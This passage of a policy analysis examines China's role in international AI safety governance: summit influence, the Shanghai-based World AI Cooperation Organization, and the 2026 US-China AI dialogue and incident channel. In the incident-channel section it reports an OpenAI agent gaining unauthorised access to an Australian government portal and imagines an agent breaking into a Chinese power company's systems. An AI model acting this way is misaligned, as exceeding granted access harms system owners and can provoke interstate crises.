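A rough comparison of countries, each with its own politics, suggests that attending summits has a weak effect on policy compared with domestic developments. The United States attended every summit and was the Network's first chair, yet its government turned away from catastrophic risk in 2025. France and India also attended, and set up institutes without mentioning loss of control. China, which the Network left out, gave catastrophic risk more attention. The comparison gives no sign that exclusion from the Network stopped Chinese officials from taking up the subject.

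Drafting records would be much better evidence. If officials had asked for briefings on loss of control soon after Bletchley, or if early drafts of the Framework had cited its declaration, the case for influence would be strong. Interviews with the drafters could show whose advice they took. They would be more useful than interviewing the experts again, since the experts have an interest in believing they influenced policy. Researchers could also compare Chinese institutions whose staff joined the foreign meetings with similar ones whose staff did not, to see whether the first group adopted tests for deception or weapons risks earlier.

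A policy that sacrificed some growth for safety would test the later steps. For example, if China required developers to test for catastrophic risks before publishing a model's weights, and to hold the model back if it failed, that would show that concern about these risks could outweigh growth. Crediting the summits with such a rule would still require evidence that it came from ideas or people they had promoted, and not from a hacking scare.

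On current evidence, contact with foreigners probably helped a few Chinese experts and gave officials some ideas and wording sooner than they would otherwise have had them. The case that attending the summits made Chinese policy focus more on catastrophic risk is weak, because the concern predated the summits and advances in AI explain most of the later changes. There is almost no evidence that taking part made Chinese models safer.

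## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government was setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) while Chinese scientists were contributing to international reports. WAICO is a treaty body based in Shanghai, and 38 countries had signed its founding agreement by November 2026. Advocates of including China often warn that a country excluded from one group will form another. China had other reasons to create WAICO and would probably have done so even with a seat in the Network, although the organisation looks like an example of what they warn about.

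### From Xi's initiative to a treaty

The idea goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. China used it to support a UN-based institution to govern AI and to object to governments forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Li warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry later described the proposal as a response to the hopes of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries.

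The government also published an action plan for global AI governance at the 2025 conference. Most of its 13 points were about using and spreading AI, through infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. One, on safety, called for risk testing, rules that vary with the level of risk, and shared information about threats.

Xi promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, and Chinese officials were stepping up preparations by June 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). But TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026.

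Twenty-nine governments signed that day. The conference that opened the next morning drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Most of these delegations had therefore not signed. Eight more governments signed two weeks later. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

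The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify it and that there were 38 founding members, as reported in Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

### What the members agreed to

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its members intend to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

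In that summary, the ministry does not mention how members will vote, who will run the organisation, who will pay for it or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. These terms will determine how much power China has as host. If China covered most of the costs, for example, the staff would find it hard to ignore Beijing's wishes. WAICO had still not begun its work in November.

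Descriptions of the organisation's work differ on how much of it concerns safety. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among the objectives. But it describes the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, none of which involves testing models for dangerous abilities.

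The Chinese research institute Zhongjiao expects the organization to have common rules for classifying the risks of large models, a joint response to cross-border AI attacks, and a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a summary of its analysis. The foreign ministry's summary includes none of this, so some of it may be what the institute hopes for rather than what the members have agreed.

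So far, officials have put access and training first. In November the ministry's spokesperson said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) lists 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries among the main results of the 2026 conference. Xi mentioned loss of control in his speech there, but WAICO's published aims contain nothing that specific.

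### Who joined

The table combines a Reuters count of the first 29 signatories, as reported by TNW, with the eight that signed in late July.

| Region | WAICO signatories, end of July 2026 | Network members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | 1 |
| Asia | 16 | 3 |
| Europe, including Russia and Georgia | 4 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 0 |
| North America and Oceania | 0 | 3 |

The Chinese foreign ministry, RCC and TNW name no signatory that belongs to the Network. But their lists are incomplete and omit most of the African countries that signed on the first day, so Kenya, the Network's only African member, could belong to both.

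Many of WAICO's members already had close ties to Beijing, so their signatures are weak evidence that the organization itself is attractive. At least nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia, have signed. India is the only one not named as a signatory.

Brazil, Indonesia and Serbia are better evidence because they also work with Western-led groups. Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Indonesia signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which warned about dangerous models. Brazil and Serbia both belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts.

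### Did exclusion produce a rival?

The timing gives the claim some support. Li proposed WAICO eight months after the Network first met in San Francisco and five months after CnAISDA's debut, which had failed to bring China a seat in the Network.

Chinese sources have also complained about exclusion. In November 2026 Li said that China opposed the creation of a "digital iron curtain" (Tao and Yin, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, 2026). Economic Daily's commentary on the ratification, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), complained that AI governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented. The Zhongjiao institute contrasted WAICO with small, exclusive groups led by the United States.

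But these complaints are mostly not about the Network. The institute cites the G7's AI process and a US-EU trade and technology council, and it objects at least as strongly to American export controls. Li's "monopoly" and "iron curtain" also describe restrictions on chips and technology much better than a group of institutes that test models. Joining the Network would not have resolved China's main grievances.

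The idea of a new institution is also older than the Network. Xi's initiative came seven months before leaders in Seoul agreed to develop a network, and already included the objection to exclusive groups. In July 2024, before the San Francisco meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which later became WAICO's main theme. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, in a speech reported by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The dates support his description, although he was a guest at a Chinese ceremony and would have been expected to say something kind.

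China has also founded international organisations in fields outside AI. In May 2025 it signed a convention in Hong Kong creating IOMed, a body for mediating disputes, and it ratified the convention soon afterwards (IOMed, 2025). Another such organisation, the International Mangrove Center, held its first council meeting in Shenzhen ten days after the WAICO ceremony (International Mangrove Center, *Welcome Observers*, 2026). The centre works with the global Convention on Wetlands, to which China has belonged for decades, so China had not been excluded from mangrove conservation. Beijing apparently likes to host international organisations whether or not others have excluded it.

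The 2023 initiative only partly explains WAICO, because it envisaged an institution within the UN framework and WAICO is outside the UN. The UN was also becoming more active. In August 2025, a month after Li's proposal, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a 40-member scientific panel on AI, as Xinhua's *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (2025) reports. China went ahead with its own organisation even though it was getting much of what it had asked for at the UN. A wish to lead explains this decision better than a lack of forums does.

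Exclusion probably mattered more for recruiting members. Chinese diplomats could truthfully tell most developing countries that the Network had not invited them either. But WAICO does not do the same work as the Network, so CnAISDA is a better example of a Chinese body influenced by the Network.

### What a second organisation costs

The most serious risk is incompatible standards. If WAICO's members adopted their own classification of model risks, regulators in Jakarta might treat a model as high-risk while regulators in London did not. Developers would need two sets of tests, and a government could choose whichever result suited it. This has not happened, because WAICO is not yet operating and the Network has published advice on testing models, not limits on what they may do. Chinese and Western experts still meet in older standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization,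 where they could settle many of the technical details.

Duplicated work is a more immediate problem. When the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue, Denmark, speaking for the EU, said both would help member states, especially developing countries, build AI capacity. WAICO has much the same purpose. The next UN dialogue is in New York in 2027, and WAICO will presumably hold meetings in Shanghai. A ministry with three or four AI specialists can't send them to every meeting.

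Joining WAICO does not oblige a country to choose between China and the West, as Brazil's and Serbia's other memberships show. But countries may end up choosing through the AI they buy. In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of pushing developing countries towards Chinese AI. If a government trains its officials to use Chinese models and builds public services around them, changing supplier later will be expensive.

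China's partners would also have to respect its political limits. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences. She found it hard to imagine China supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model from local data, which is meant to reduce Taiwan's dependence on Chinese models. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but could hardly join a Chinese-led organisation of sovereign states, so WAICO is less open than its supporters suggest.

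### What it could add

WAICO's clearest advantage is that it includes countries the Network never invited, among them several in Latin America and Central Asia. Many members will use powerful models they cannot test, and the free models they download will often be Chinese.

There is a good safety argument for helping these countries. In Xinhua's *专家：中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段* (2026), the head of a digital economy academy in Singapore said that controlling risks without building capacity could create a new kind of technological inequality. He thought AI safety would have a firmer basis if more countries could develop and govern the technology. He also said Southeast Asian countries want to help write the rules as well as use the products.

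WAICO could use some of the training places to teach officials how to check a model's safeguards or investigate an incident. An office in Shanghai would also be well placed to pass members' reports of problems to Chinese developers. But the foreign ministry's summary of the agreement does not mention a reporting system.

Member governments seem more interested in development than in safety. Ethiopia's technology ministry said joining reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. The Pakistani columnist Hasan Muhammad wrote in China Economic Net's *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that unilateral governance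 was giving way to "something more representative".

Chinese state media published all these views and had no reason to look for critics. An Asian diplomat who spoke to Reuters was less enthusiastic, saying that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity and that it "portrays itself" as their advocate. Still, Costigan thought the offer would matter to countries without frontier developers, which is most of the world. She warned that policymakers in Washington would probably dismiss language that was not meant for them.

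Schaefer was more sceptical about WAICO's prospects, noting that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations had not been particularly successful. She found this offer more attractive than most, but wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she believed it was gaining support. Nine more countries have joined since the ceremony, and none of the eight that signed in July is a leading AI power.

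WAICO's main weakness as a safety body is that China is its only known member with several developers near the frontier. The other 37 members add very little to the share of frontier development it covers. WAICO might help its members use AI more safely and might give them some influence over Chinese developers, but it cannot set limits for American ones. Although the Zhongjiao institute describes two rival paths, it lists joint control of models that could help make biological weapons among the areas where cooperation is feasible. Such control would require the participation of the United States, which has not signed up to WAICO.

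## Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China can discuss AI safety without belonging to the same organisation. Their officials first did so in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 their leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments have said little about how the dialogue or the channel will work.

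### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the state and commerce departments. China sent officials from six bodies, including the foreign, science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China.

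The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though both sides called them constructive. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates, saying that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The White House's list of participants only partly supports this. The American team's two leaders worked on national security and diplomacy, and several of the Chinese bodies deal with technology. The list does not show how many people on either side had ever tested an AI model.

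Later in 2024, Biden and Xi both said that humans, not AI, should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. Both governments probably gave up little by making the statement, but it named a specific decision that machines should not make, and both confirmed it in public.

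Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the Geneva talks "modest". The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk for two years, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### The agreements in Beijing and Washington

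MacCarthy and Schonander say Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, revived interest in talks. In May, the Carnegie Endowment argued that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and pose similar risks.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but about four months passed before they took place. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported them on 21 September, alongside trade consultations held just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

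On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By 26 September, however, both governments had announced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements.

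| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary chatbot could exploit the difference in wording. The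 difference in dates is a more practical problem, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

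### Shenzhen, and whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control. In that account, the term "super intelligence" appears only in Trump's remarks, where he lists it with farm products and energy as an area for cooperation.

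According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". Without a definition, the remark doesn't commit either country to anything.

Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an attack. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions, so it is unclear which version, if either,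 Xi accepted. The agreement is therefore weaker than the nuclear statement of 2024, which both leaders affirmed.

It is also unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported comments afterwards mention a separate round of talks on AI. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The AI teams may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

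The next opportunity for direct talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). AI is likely to come up. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a preview by Global Governance Media, lists "super intelligence" under the theme of innovation, but the preview is not the official agenda, and the placement suggests more interest in promoting AI than in making it safe. The two leaders may also have little time for AI, because they have tariff cuts to settle and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

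### How the incident channel would work

Bessent said the channel would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents. If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese electricity company's computers by mistake, China might see the intrusion as an attack by the American government and prepare to retaliate. Washington could use the channel to explain promptly what had happened and help China stop the agent.

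Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warned in May that people could mistake malfunctioning AI systems for deliberate attacks. The danger is realistic, since ChinaTechNews reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June.

The channel would work quickly only if developers in both countries reported incidents quickly to their own governments. Many AI incidents will begin with a company or its customers, and officials can pass on a warning only after someone has told them about the problem. The Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared the channel, instead connected governments that controlled their own missiles.

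#### What triggers a warning

The governments have not said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a notification should contain, as Berkowitz noted. A low threshold could bury important warnings among reports of routine faults, while a high one may lead officials to wait until the damage is obvious. The governments could start with a few clear cases, such as an AI system breaking into critical infrastructure in the other country, or criminals stealing a model with dangerous abilities.

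Even with a clear threshold, a government might keep quiet if a warning would expose a secret project or a weakness in its defences. Accidents involving civilian products would probably be easier to report than those involving the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

#### Who staffs it

Neither government has said who will send and receive the warnings. Bessent has been the main American spokesman for the talks, but his department, the Treasury, does not test AI models. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China was considering sending Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. Cai could get ministries to act, but would need experts to explain a technical warning.

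The channel needs staff who are available at any hour, can understand such a warning, and know which developer or regulator to call. CnAISDA has no known staff of its own, while the Cyberspace Administration has legal power over developers. A mix of technical specialists and regulators would be better than either alone.

#### What must follow

The September texts do not require a government to answer a warning, investigate it or restrict a model. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect at this stage.

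Each side could start more modestly by promising to name a technical contact and to acknowledge warnings within a fixed time. Xiao has also suggested that the two countries run exercises based on imagined AI incidents, jointly or in parallel. These would reveal missing contacts and unclear instructions before a real emergency.

### The planned exchange on testing

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose that they share unreleased models with each other, so the exchange could avoid the most serious risks of leaks from joint testing.

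MacCarthy and Schonander recommend starting the talks with a short list of risks: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. They would leave out chip controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models, since any of these could turn a technical discussion into a dispute about trade or power.

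They also favour "parallel" action, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would explain how it finds and reduces a risk, then decide for itself what to do. Neither would have to trust the other to keep an agreement, and cooperation could begin while relations were poor. But parallel action could not deliver the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed as an option. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further and seek limits on China's AI development, along with modest limits on American capabilities.

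The two sides should be able to find subjects to discuss. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents for common ground. Officials may find it harder to agree on how to conduct the exchange. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the experts in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, supports sharing methods for evaluating models but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". American testers have more experience in some areas, so they would have to avoid turning the exchange into a lesson.

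### Direct talks compared with membership of the Network

In direct talks, American and Chinese officials can discuss things they would not tell the Network's other members. If the Americans found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, for example, they could describe it to Beijing without spreading the details more widely. There is no public evidence that the two governments have exchanged anything secret about AI, so this is still only a potential advantage. They also would not need eleven members to agree before acting.

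The channel could also carry a warning within minutes, while the Network has announced no incident-reporting system. But two months after the September announcement, neither government had said that the channel was working.

#### Dependence on the two leaders

The talks depend heavily on how well Trump and Xi get along. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant this as praise, but it is also a reason to worry about what happens after he leaves office.

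The Network has so far been more durable than the direct talks. Its members kept meeting after the American government changed in 2025. The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden, and Trump did not revive the dialogue until more than a year after returning to office.

Chip controls also threaten the talks. The United States tightened them again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Triolo as saying that a technical dialogue will be harder to hold if Americans publicly describe China's AI progress as dependent on theft and loopholes. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. That might get China to accept stricter limits, but a later dispute over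 chips could destroy the pact. Keeping the subjects separate seems safer for a warning channel, which both countries would need most when relations were bad.

#### Countries outside the room

Direct talks between the United States and China exclude every other country. If Beijing warned Washington about a dangerous Chinese model, hospitals in London would learn of it only if one of the two governments passed the warning on. Cai Cuihong objects to a "closed club" of a few technological powers and wants developing countries included. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's CISS, wants to extend the two countries' statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then take it to the United Nations.

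### Does China's absence from the Network still matter?

Direct talks partly make up for leaving China out of the Network. The United States and China have most of the frontier developers, so a working channel between them would cover many of the incidents that matter most. It would also give the United States a way to receive Chinese warnings, which Chinese membership in the Network would not provide at present. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News before the September summit that the leaders did not need a formal agreement. She thought they could make cooperation politically easier just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

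Direct talks between the United States and China do not replace the Network's work on common testing methods. Even successful talks would not give Chinese testers a say in the Network's guidance, or give British and Singaporean testers regular contact with their Chinese counterparts. China's absence from the Network therefore matters less to the United States than before the talks resumed, but about as much to the other members.

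The talks are also more likely to last if technical staff meet regularly. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists in both governments to talk often and to reach each other outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026) similarly argue that the two countries need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. Staff who already know each other can judge whether a warning is credible, and they can keep working while their leaders quarrel.

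The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious American partner because it tests frontier models, though its evaluations of "adversary" AI may make Chinese officials wary. China would have to choose among several institutions to represent it or create a joint team. Officials with authority would still need to attend, because testers cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

MacCarthy and Schonander think such contacts could eventually grow into a wider network of government experts. They call China's exclusion from the existing network unfortunate, but they would want any larger forum to exchange technical knowledge without trying to regulate AI.
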